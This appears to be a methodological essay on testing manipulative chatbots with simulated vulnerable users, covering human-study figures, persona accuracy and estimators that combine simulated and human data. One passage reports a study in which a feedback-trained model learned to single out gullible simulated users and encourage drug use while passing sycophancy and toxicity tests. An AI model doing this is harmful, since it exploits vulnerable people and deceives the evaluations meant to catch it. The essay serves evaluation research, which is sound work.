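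Participants shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one, an effect of about 30 percentage points. These figures include shifts from one harmful option to another. A second manipulative chatbot, which also had a list of psychological tactics such as guilt trips, was no more effective, at 41.5%.

Harmful shifts were more common in the financial half, where people chose products such as fitness trackers, than in the emotional half. Sabour and colleagues conclude from this that people were more susceptible there. But harmful shifts were also more common in the financial half with the neutral chatbot. The financial rate was 61.4% with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one, an effect of 33 points, which is about the same as in the emotional half. The abstract gives different financial figures, which imply an effect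 of 26.5 points.

These participants were probably less vulnerable than the general population, because the researchers excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical illness to protect people from distress. The researchers also gave everyone the problems of an imaginary user. Someone who reads about a stranger's low self-esteem may respond differently from someone who has lived with it for years.

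Participants had filled in questionnaires on self-esteem, social support and personality beforehand, so the researchers could look for traits that predicted harmful shifts. In the financial half, people with lower self-esteem made worse shifts (p = .03). In the emotional half, people who felt more bound by social norms made better ones (p = .008). Emotional stability and social support had no significant association with the shifts in either half. The two significant results came from an analysis with 27 predictors in each half, not counting the type of chatbot, so we would expect two or three by chance.

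Even a solid result of this kind would not show who is susceptible, because the analysis combined the people whom the AI tried to influence with the control group, as the country comparisons in the DeepMind study did. The researchers would have to test whether the manipulative chatbot's effect varies with self-esteem, and their study was too small for that. Suppose we divide the emotional half into two equal groups by self-esteem, combine the manipulative chatbots and treat every decision as independent. The effect would then have to differ between the two groups by about 25 points, nearly as much as the whole effect, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

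For a rare vulnerability, a random sample would have to be far larger than the 13,600 people in the earlier loneliness example. If 2% of people have the vulnerability, detecting the same 4-point gap takes about 62,500 participants. Detecting a 20-point gap takes only 2,500, but the estimate then depends on about 50 vulnerable people, half of whom talked to the persuader. Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people would reduce the 62,500 to 4,900, but the researchers would have to seek out 2,450 people because they are easy to harm, then try to manipulate half of them.

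### The case for simulating vulnerable people

A simulated conversation puts no vulnerable person at risk. The tester can repeat it with increasingly strong persuaders until something goes wrong, which no ethics committee would allow with a depressed volunteer. *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2025) adds that simulation avoids collecting more personal data, which matters when the data concern someone's mental health.

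Researchers have already used simulated vulnerable users to find a failure that would have been very hard to study in people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, where the model acted as a therapist, most users rewarded good advice, but in one version 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged that behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before the training. Repeating this with real users would have required repeatedly retraining a chatbot on vulnerable people's feedback while it learned to harm them.

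Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small share of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems right, because the experiment didn't need to portray users accurately to show that training can produce this behaviour.

Some uses of simulated personas require them to reveal vulnerability the way real people do. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on simulated lonely users to check whether it targets lonely people. The personas announce their loneliness in the first message, whereas real lonely people tend to give only indirect cues, such as mentioning that they are up late again. A chatbot that has learned to exploit indirect cues might behave well with every persona, and the company would release it.

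The ethical argument is a reason to use simulation, but it doesn't show that the results are accurate. Pratelli and Petrocchi call simulated people "approximations, not moral stand-ins for humans" and urge researchers to confirm findings with a small human sample before acting on them. A small sample could reveal that simulated vulnerable people react far too strongly on average, but for the reasons above, it could not confirm a gap of a few points.

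### When the prompt contains the result

Williams and colleagues had a language model write the vulnerable users' backgrounds, with instructions to imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and easy to convince. They report that the chatbot learned to target these users even without being told that they were gullible. Writing gullibility into the prompt was reasonable for their experiment, which needed gullible simulated users, but a tester can't do this when trying to find out who is gullible.

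Suppose a tester adds "You are lonely and easily swayed" to Ruth's prompt, and her belief in the investment fund rises by 40 points instead of 25. The extra 15 points measure how well the model follows the instruction to be easily swayed, so they aren't evidence that loneliness makes people more susceptible. The tester would see the same increase even if loneliness made people harder to manipulate.

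Deleting "easily swayed" removes only the obvious part of the problem. The model has presumably been trained on many stories about swindlers and lonely widows, so "lonely" alone could have the same effect. The 15 points would then measure a stereotype, and the simulation provides no evidence of whether it is true.

A small test in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) shows that such a result can mean little. Simulated participants chose among several options, one preselected as the default. The researchers built one persona to resist this nudge and another to accept it, by setting some of their questionnaire answers to extremes that the literature associates with each tendency. The "resistant" persona accepted the default 56% of the time and the "susceptible" one 74%.

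The order is correct, but the researchers had built the personas to produce it. Real people accepted the default 88% of the time, so even the "susceptible" persona accepted it less often than the average person. These acceptance rates alone also don't measure the nudge's effect. People chose the same option about 51% of the time without the nudge, so it added about 37 points. Lee and Wang call this test preliminary, partly because the model may not have received the longest prompts in full.

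Some models give in too easily. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI agents responded to nudges much more strongly than people did. When a vulnerable persona gives in, a tester needs to check how often the same model gives in without the vulnerability.

### Questionnaire answers instead of labels

A tester can avoid the circularity by replacing the label with answers that real people gave, then comparing the simulation with something the same people did:

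1. People fill in a questionnaire, for example about loneliness, and also do a task that the questionnaire doesn't mention.
2. The model receives one person's answers word for word, without a label such as "lonely" and without any information about how that person did on the task.
3. The model does the task as that person, and the tester repeats this for everyone in the sample.
4. The tester calculates how strongly loneliness predicts the results among people and among their simulations, and compares the two.

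Ruth's prompt might now state that she "often" lacks companionship and "sometimes" feels left out. The model can still classify her as lonely and apply a stereotype, but the tester can detect this by comparing its output with the results of the real Ruth and other people with similar answers, who have done the same task.

Pratelli and Petrocchi used this method to study personality and misinformation. Their data came from 336 Americans who had rated themselves on 30 statements about the "Big Five" personality traits. The same people had also rated the accuracy of 24 news headlines, half of them false, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The researchers gave each person's 30 answers to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and had the models rate the same headlines. The outcome was *news discernment*, the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones:

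$$\text{discernment} = \bar{r}_{\text{true}} - \bar{r}_{\text{false}}$$

The table shows how each trait correlated with discernment. The ranges for GPT-4o cover four combinations of answer wording and sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is).

| Trait | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.35 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
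| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Negative emotionality | −0.02 | −0.59 to −0.52 |

GPT-4o got the sign right for the three traits that were significantly related to discernment among people, but it exaggerated all three correlations. For the other two, it produced strong relationships that the human data don't show. One of these two is negative emotionality, a tendency to anxiety, sadness and mood swings, which is the closest of the five traits to a psychological vulnerability. Its correlation with discernment among the 336 people has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.09, so chance can't explain the difference from GPT-4o's result. A tester who relied on GPT-4o would conclude that anxious and unhappy people need the most protection from false news, although in this sample they were about as good as anyone else at recognising it.

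Other human studies give GPT-4o only a little support. Pratelli and Petrocchi list six that tested whether people with more negative emotionality believe false headlines more, and only one, from Singapore, found that they do. Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest that models may overestimate the vulnerability of such people because of a known bias towards socially desirable traits. They also warn that linking a trait to gullibility can stigmatise people who have it, which is a good reason not to publish a link found only in a simulation.

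The error looks much smaller in rating points than in correlations. In a regression with all five traits, one extra point of negative emotionality (on a five-point scale) lowered GPT-4o's discernment by 0.07 to 0.10 points, while the human estimate was +0.02 and not significant. Part of the large correlation comes from the other traits, because people high in negative emotionality tended to be less conscientious, and GPT-4o treated conscientiousness as protective.

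The rest comes from flattening, meaning that discernment varied much less overall in the simulations than among people. One extra point of open-mindedness raised discernment by 0.24 points among people and by only 0.10 to 0.14 points in GPT-4o, but the correlation was higher in GPT-4o because of this smaller variation.

With GPT-3.5, personas with more negative emotionality believed false headlines more when the prompt gave their answers on an ordinary agree–disagree scale, but less when it worded the answers more descriptively. Researchers therefore still need to try several formats, even when they use real questionnaire answers.

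Both models are old, and judging a headline is different from resisting a persuader. The headlines date from early 2020, so GPT-4o may have learned from its training data which ones were false. The study also compared only correlations across the whole sample, so without a shuffle test it can't show whether the simulations fit the individuals.

### From one questionnaire to another

Researchers can use a similar method when they have several questionnaires but no task. Lee and Wang gave three open-weight models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them complete a different one as that person. The people came from the 2,058-member panel behind Twin-2K-500. The 15 questionnaires covered subjects such as empathy, need for closure and green values. Each model simulated 40 people for each of 139 combinations of a first and a second questionnaire.

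The models reproduced the relationships between traits fairly well. For each of the 139 combinations, Lee and Wang calculated the correlation between the two questionnaires, once among people and once in the simulation. The simulated correlations had the same sign as the human ones in 83% to 87% of cases, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.70 to 0.73.

The models were less accurate about the strength of these relationships. In the largest set, which had 75 combinations with only a distant theoretical connection, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.146. Predicting the average human correlation for all 75 would therefore have given an average error of at most 0.146, while the models' errors were between 0.19 and 0.30. Like the item-mean baseline, this baseline uses human results that the models didn't see. Some of the models' error is also noise, because each simulated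 correlation is based on only 40 people. Lee and Wang acknowledge that they didn't compare the models with any simpler method.

They also checked whether each simulation matched the person it was based on. The correlation between a person's real and simulated scores on the second questionnaire averaged only 0.15 to 0.21, and it was negative for 22 to 28 of the 139 combinations, depending on the model. A model can therefore learn that anxious people tend to be less conscientious without correctly predicting who is anxious.

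When one of the models received a person's answers to all the other questionnaires, the average correlation rose to 0.42. For negative emotionality it was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.21 from single questionnaires. If a tester used this simulation to find the most anxious tenth of a population, and scores were normally distributed, the simulation's top tenth would include about 27% of those people, while random selection would include 10%. That might help the tester decide whom to invite to a study, but it would miss nearly three quarters of the group, and the tester still wouldn't know whether anxious people are easier to manipulate.

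The choice of questionnaire seems to matter as much as the number. For 10 of 13 traits, the best single questionnaire gave a higher correlation than all the others together, although the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results, which favours it in this comparison. A persona meant to represent a depressed person probably needs that person's answers about depression more than their answers to another fourteen questionnaires on other subjects.

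A successful check may not apply to the next version of a model. On a smaller set of 14 combinations, two older versions of Llama each got the sign right 13 times, while the newest of the three got it right only 10 times. The difference could be chance, but it is enough reason to repeat the check after an update. Qwen was also inconsistent about the same pair of traits. Its simulated correlation between empathy and conscientiousness was 0.63 when it received answers about empathy, but −0.41 when it received answers about conscientiousness.

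### Loneliness, depression and delusion

Two studies, one by Pratelli and Petrocchi and the other by Lee and Wang, tested personality traits in people recruited for ordinary surveys. None of their scales measures loneliness, depression or proneness to delusion, and neither study included a persuader. Their results are a reason for caution about simulating vulnerable people, but they don't show how accurately a model reproduces the susceptibility of someone with depression.

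The data from Sabour and colleagues would allow a more direct comparison because they include a manipulative conversation and earlier answers about self-esteem and social support. A tester could build a persona from each participant's answers and give it the same problems and chatbots. If low self-esteem raised the manipulative chatbot's effect by 50 points among the personas, the comparison would probably reveal the exaggeration. It couldn't show much more than that, because the corresponding figure for the human participants would have a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. The study also excluded anyone who reported a mental illness.

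Records of real harmful conversations cover some of the people experiments leave out. The personas in *Lost in Delusion* draw on such cases, and testers can use the records to check whether simulated users write like real ones. But court filings and clinical reports mostly describe people who came to harm, so they can't show who is more susceptible. Suppose 75% of the people in these records were lonely. If the same share of people who had similar conversations without coming to harm were lonely too, loneliness made no difference. To measure its effect, researchers would also need a sample of conversations that didn't lead to harm.

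Researchers could test this directly without using harmful persuasion. They could measure loneliness in volunteers, randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for something harmless, such as a different way of storing vegetables, and run personas with the same questionnaire answers through the same conversations. A simulation would fail if it greatly exaggerated the difference in persuasion between lonely volunteers and the others. Passing would be weaker evidence, because someone who resists a chatbot's advice about vegetables may not resist one that has been their main company for six months.

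## Combining simulated and human participants

A simulated panel that fails some of these checks can still be useful if the tester also recruits people. The tester can use a small human sample to measure how far off the simulation is, then correct a much larger simulated sample. The corrected average is unbiased even when the simulation is poor, but with current simulations the method only slightly reduces the number of people needed.

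### How people correct a simulation

Suppose a tester wants to know how much people in some population would agree with buying Ruth's investment fund after talking to the persuader. The tester runs 10,000 personas drawn from that population, and their average rating is 45. The tester also recruits 500 real people at random from the same population and builds a persona of each. The people average 31 and their personas average 43, so the simulation is 12 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is $45 - 12 = 33$.

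In general, the estimate is the average simulated answer over everyone, plus the average of the human answer minus the simulated one in the human sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the simulated answer for a profile, $y_i$ is a real person's answer, $N$ is the number of personas and $n$ is the number of people. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

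The estimate is unbiased if the people are a random sample. Let $\theta$ be the true average and $m$ the simulation's average over the whole population. The first term is $m$ on average and the second term, the correction, is $\theta - m$ on average, so their sum is $\theta$ on average, whatever $m$ is. For example, if a model outputs 100 for everybody, the correction is the human average minus 100, and the estimate is the human average.

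The argument fails if the human sample isn't random. If all 500 people are students, the tester has measured the simulation's error only for students. The argument also fails if the tester trained the model or chose the prompt using the same 500 answers, because the error then looks smaller than it is.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this method with treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones once they match some human results. They cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them without correction was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

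### What the correction saves

The human-only estimate in the example was 31, and the correction raised it to 33. The personas of the 500 people averaged 2 points less than those of the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many sceptics. How much of those 2 points to add depends on how well the personas predict people, so better versions of the estimator include a weight $\lambda$:

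$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic estimator, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human answers. The weight matters because the basic estimator can be less precise than using people alone. If the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones but are unrelated to them, the differences $y_i - f(x_i)$ have twice the variance of the human answers, and an estimate from 1,000 people is only as precise as one from 500 people without the simulation.

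With the best $\lambda$ and a practically unlimited number of personas, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and human answers across people. A sample of $n$ people therefore does the work of $n/(1-\rho^2)$. The digital twins in the megastudy explained 4.4% of the differences between people. At that level, 1,000 people do the work of about 1,046. At 50%, they would do the work of 2,000. Even a perfect simulation has a limit, because people are inconsistent. If only 61.2% of the variance is stable, as in Twin-2K-500, 1,000 people can do the work of at most about 2,600.

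The gains in real applications have been small too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In a second application, to two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

Adjusting for people's first ratings is cheaper and often reduces the number of participants needed by more. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, 1,000 people give about as much precision as 2,800 would without the adjustment. If a persona's prompt includes the person's first rating, its prediction may also correlate at 0.8 with the final rating just by repeating the first, so the tester should count only what the persona adds to the first rating. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends including model predictions in an ordinary regression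 alongside such earlier measurements. In its application to a technology platform, predictions based on users' earlier activity added little to the earlier measurement of the outcome.

The tester has to recalculate these savings for each subgroup gap because they depend on the correlation within each of the four cells (persuaded and control, in each group). If personas explain 4.4% of the variance in every cell, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 4,680 people instead of 4,900. If they explain half the variance among young people but none among old people, it takes about 3,675 people.

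Flattening can leave a tester needing as many human participants as without the simulation. If a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, as some did in the housing experiment, human data can correct the group's average, but the identical answers can't predict who differs from that average.

There is some evidence that model predictions can help detect differences in treatment effects. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) introduces a method that calibrates these predictions against human outcomes, and the method detected such differences more often in simulations based on a real trial. But it corrects only averages, so it can't correct a list of the most susceptible individuals.

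### Choosing an estimator for an experiment

To estimate a persuader's effect, the tester corrects the average in each condition and subtracts one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives a family of estimators that use predictions to reduce variance while remaining unbiased for the average effect. The table shows the main ones.

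| Estimator | How it uses the simulation | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Ignores it | Predictions are almost unrelated to people's answers |
| GREG | Applies the full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | Predictions are very good |
| PPI++ | Uses one tuned $\lambda$ for both conditions | Predictions are about equally good in both conditions |
| Doubly tuned | Tunes a separate $\lambda$ for each condition | The simulation predicts one condition better than the other |
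| Difference in predictions | Runs each persona with and without the persuader | A persona's two answers are positively correlated |

Running each persona in both conditions helps because a sceptical persona tends to give low ratings in both, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels out its scepticism. The tester can tune this estimator too.

In practice, the choice of estimator may matter less than the quality of the predictions. The guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), works through an invented study with a budget of $5,000, where a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on 1,000 human responses gives a standard error of 0.0595, while the estimators that use predictions all give standard errors between 0.0431 and 0.0443.

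In this example, the best design still uses 97% of the budget for human participants (970 people, alongside 7,500 simulated participants). The example is optimistic because its invented predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 and 0.77, while the twins in the megastudy had an average correlation of 0.197. The guide describes the reduction in variance as modest for correlations above 0.3 and substantial above 0.5.

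### Reusing a correction for a new persuader

These estimators need human results for each persuader being tested. A tester would prefer to learn the correction once and apply it to later persuaders without recruiting more people. For example, if the real people whose personas output 60 gave an average response of 45, the tester could replace every later simulated 60 with 45. Persson and colleagues show that this method recovers the human effect under two conditions.

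The first is **surrogacy**. Among people with the same profile and the same simulated answer, those who met the persuader must give the same real answers on average as those who didn't. Suppose a persuader mentions Ruth's dead husband, and this changes real widows' answers but not their personas' answers. Widows who met the persuader then have the same simulated answers as widows who didn't, but different real ones, so correcting the simulated answers cannot recover the effect.

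The second is **comparability**, which means the relationship between simulated and real answers has to be the same where the tester applies it as where the tester learned it. A correction learned from students talking about recycling may be wrong for widows talking about their savings.

Persson and colleagues tried this on headlines from Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. The uncorrected model predicted a reduction of 0.045 points, a linear correction raised this to 0.056, and two more flexible corrections gave 0.072 and 0.079. Persson and colleagues say the flexible corrections close the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but these corrections recovered only about two thirds of the human effect.

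A tester can check surrogacy on past experiments by comparing the corrected answers with the real ones separately in each condition. A consistent error in either condition shows that the correction doesn't work. Finding no such error is weaker evidence that it does work, because a new persuader may use a tactic that the old ones did not. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation could help most. In tests of manipulation, those cases are new tactics and people too vulnerable to recruit.

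They also give a formula for deciding how many people to recruit for a new treatment. The expected loss with a pilot of $n_p$ people is

$$L(n_p) = n_p c + N\ell \cdot \Pr\big(|\hat{\tau} - \tau| > \kappa\big)$$

where $c$ is the cost per participant, $N$ is now the number of eventual users, $\ell$ is the loss per user from a wrong decision, and $\kappa$ is the smallest error that matters. Suppose a chatbot will have 10 million users and a wrong decision costs a dollar for each of them. Reducing the probability of that decision by one percentage point is worth $100,000, which pays for 20,000 participants at $5 each. For a manipulative persuader, $c$ also has to include any harm to the participants.

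### How many people a simulation is worth

Gao and colleagues measure a simulation's value as an *equivalent sample size*, the number of people whose data an ordinary prediction algorithm must be trained on to predict as well as the language model does.

GPT-4 was given personas of respondents to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey, and asked to predict four facts about them. The table shows the lower limits of 95% confidence intervals for a random forest and a penalised regression.

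| Outcome | Random forest | Penalised regression |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 590 | 676 |
| Drinks alcohol | 41 | 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 | 20 |
| Smokes | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about home ownership for 24% of people and about smoking for 23%, yet its predictions were worth about 600 people for home ownership and possibly only one for smoking. Presumably this is because most people don't smoke, so an algorithm can have a low error rate by predicting that nobody does.

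Gao and colleagues extend the measure to subgroup effects. The tester asks the model directly how much a treatment would change the outcome for a person with a given profile, then compares the model's predictions with those of an algorithm trained on a randomised experiment. The scoring uses the transformed outcomes from the section on defining susceptibility. Gao and colleagues did not apply this method to data, so they give no estimate of how many people a simulation is worth for predicting susceptibility.

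A large equivalent sample size would also need careful interpretation, because effects are hard to estimate even from human data. Suppose a persuader moves everyone by 4 points, and a useless simulation predicts that it moves nobody. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an algorithm that simply compares the two conditions needs about 157 people to bring its typical error down to the simulation's 4 points. The useless simulation would therefore have an equivalent sample size of 157. Testers should also calculate the equivalent sample size of a trivial prediction, such as no effect or the same effect for everyone, and look at the difference between the two.

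### A validation procedure

Testers can rule out some simulations before paying for a large human study. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two cheap checks, which test whether the answers are logically consistent and whether they match what people with a stake in the result expect. They applied the checks to nine models on a task related to content moderation and fact-checking, using backstories, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt. No model or method fully passed the checks.

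For a simulated persuadee, a consistency check might ask how much it agrees with a statement and with its opposite. If Ruth's persona answers 80 to both, it has failed the check and the tester can stop there. An expectation check might require arguments to move personas more than bare assertions do. The plainly prompted persuadees failed this check, and the Bayesian one passed. Expectations about groups are riskier, because if a tester expects old people to be gullible, a simulation can pass by reproducing that stereotype.

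A simulation that survives these checks can go through the full procedure:

1. **Fix the groups and criteria.** Before seeing any results, the tester writes down the groups, the topics, the outcome, which of the four criteria (sign, ranking, size or top tenth) applies, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. **Collect a human pilot.** The tester samples people at random from each group, records their first ratings and randomly assigns them to the persuader or a control conversation. Personas get only information from before the conversation. If the tester wants to choose between prompts, one part of the data is for choosing and the rest is for testing.
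3. **Run the baselines.** The simulation has to beat the item mean and pass the shuffle test if the tester wants to use it for individuals. For effects, it has to beat the assumption that everyone moves by the same amount.
4. **Test each gap.** The tester compares every simulated gap with the human one, including its confidence interval, and reports all of them.
5. **Correct or reject.** If the simulation predicts differences within a group, the tester uses the human data to correct that group's average. If it doesn't, the tester reports the human results alone.
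6. **Repeat after changes.** A new version of the persuadee model, a new prompt, a new topic or a persuader with new tactics can each invalidate the result.

How much the tester can learn from the pilot depends on its size. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and human answers has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38, so the simulation could reduce the number of human participants needed by anywhere from 0 to about 15%.

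Testing simulated gaps between groups takes far more people. Suppose a pilot of 4,900 people finds a human gap of 4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.8, and the tester accepts errors of up to 3 points. A simulated gap of 12 fails because it is at least 5.2 points too large. A simulated gap of 5 is only 1 point from the human estimate, but it neither passes nor fails because the human gap could be as small as 1.2, which would make the error 3.8 points. With the same estimates, the tester would need about 9,600 people for it to pass.

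Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure a model's bias would be just as happy using the human data alone. For a single experiment on one persuader, the human data will often be enough. Simulation is more attractive when the tester expects to run many similar experiments, provided that the correction for the model's bias carries over between them.

### What each use requires

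Not every use of a simulated panel needs the whole procedure.

| Use | What the simulation has to get right | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting the wording of a study | Plausible ways to misread a question | A researcher's judgment of each problem |
| Comparing persuader models | The order of their average effects | Human results for several persuaders of different strength |
| Ranking groups by risk | The sign and order of the gaps | A randomised human experiment large enough to detect gaps |
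| Declaring a system safe for a group | The size of the effect, including rare large shifts | Human participants from that group |

**Piloting wording** is the least demanding use of simulated participants, because a researcher can spot a flawed question without knowing whether the personas are realistic. Hazra and colleagues describe a survey question about how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past 30 days. Simulated participants who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, while those who knew more answered "often" because they thought they could. The question therefore fails to separate exposure to AI-generated content from the ability to detect it.

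Stanford (2025) also lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulated subjects. This is riskier, because simulations often exaggerate effects. If the real effect is 4 points and the simulation gives 8, the tester will recruit about 306 people instead of 1,225, and the study will have only about a 29% chance of finding the effect.

Many researchers argue that imperfect simulations are still useful for generating hypotheses, since a human study will test the promising ones. A tester could simulate hundreds of combinations of tactic and personality, then recruit people to test only the most alarming. Hullman and colleagues see the appeal, partly because small human pilots also produce many false positives. But they report that, in a large replication project, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects and also found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not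 significant in people.

If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, at those rates the simulation flags about 8 true ones and 75 false ones, so a flagged hypothesis is no more likely to be true than one picked at random. If it flagged only 20% of the false ones, nearly a third of the flagged hypotheses would be true, and the search would be worthwhile. Significance is also a poor filter, because a tester can make almost any simulated effect significant by running more personas. Ranking hypotheses by simulated effect size makes more sense. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, the model got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

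Researchers comparing persuaders need human results for at least a few of them, because the choice of simulated persuadee can change which persuader ranks first. Ranking groups by risk requires an experiment with human participants that measures how susceptibility differs between groups. Until one exists, a simulated ranking can suggest whom to recruit, but it shouldn't be used to decide who gets protection.

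**Declaring a system safe for a group** requires the most human participants. Suppose the tester considers an average shift below 4 points acceptable, and the true shift is 1 point. For an 80% chance of showing that the shift is below 4, the tester needs about 1,700 people from that group, or about 1,640 with twins as good as those in the megastudy. Even if the average shift is small, forty people in a thousand could be highly susceptible, so the study also has to measure how many people act on what the persuader told them.

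Showing that a system is unsafe can take much less evidence. If a chatbot advises a simulated lonely user to stop taking her heart pills, the developer has found a fault, whether or not a real user would have followed the advice.
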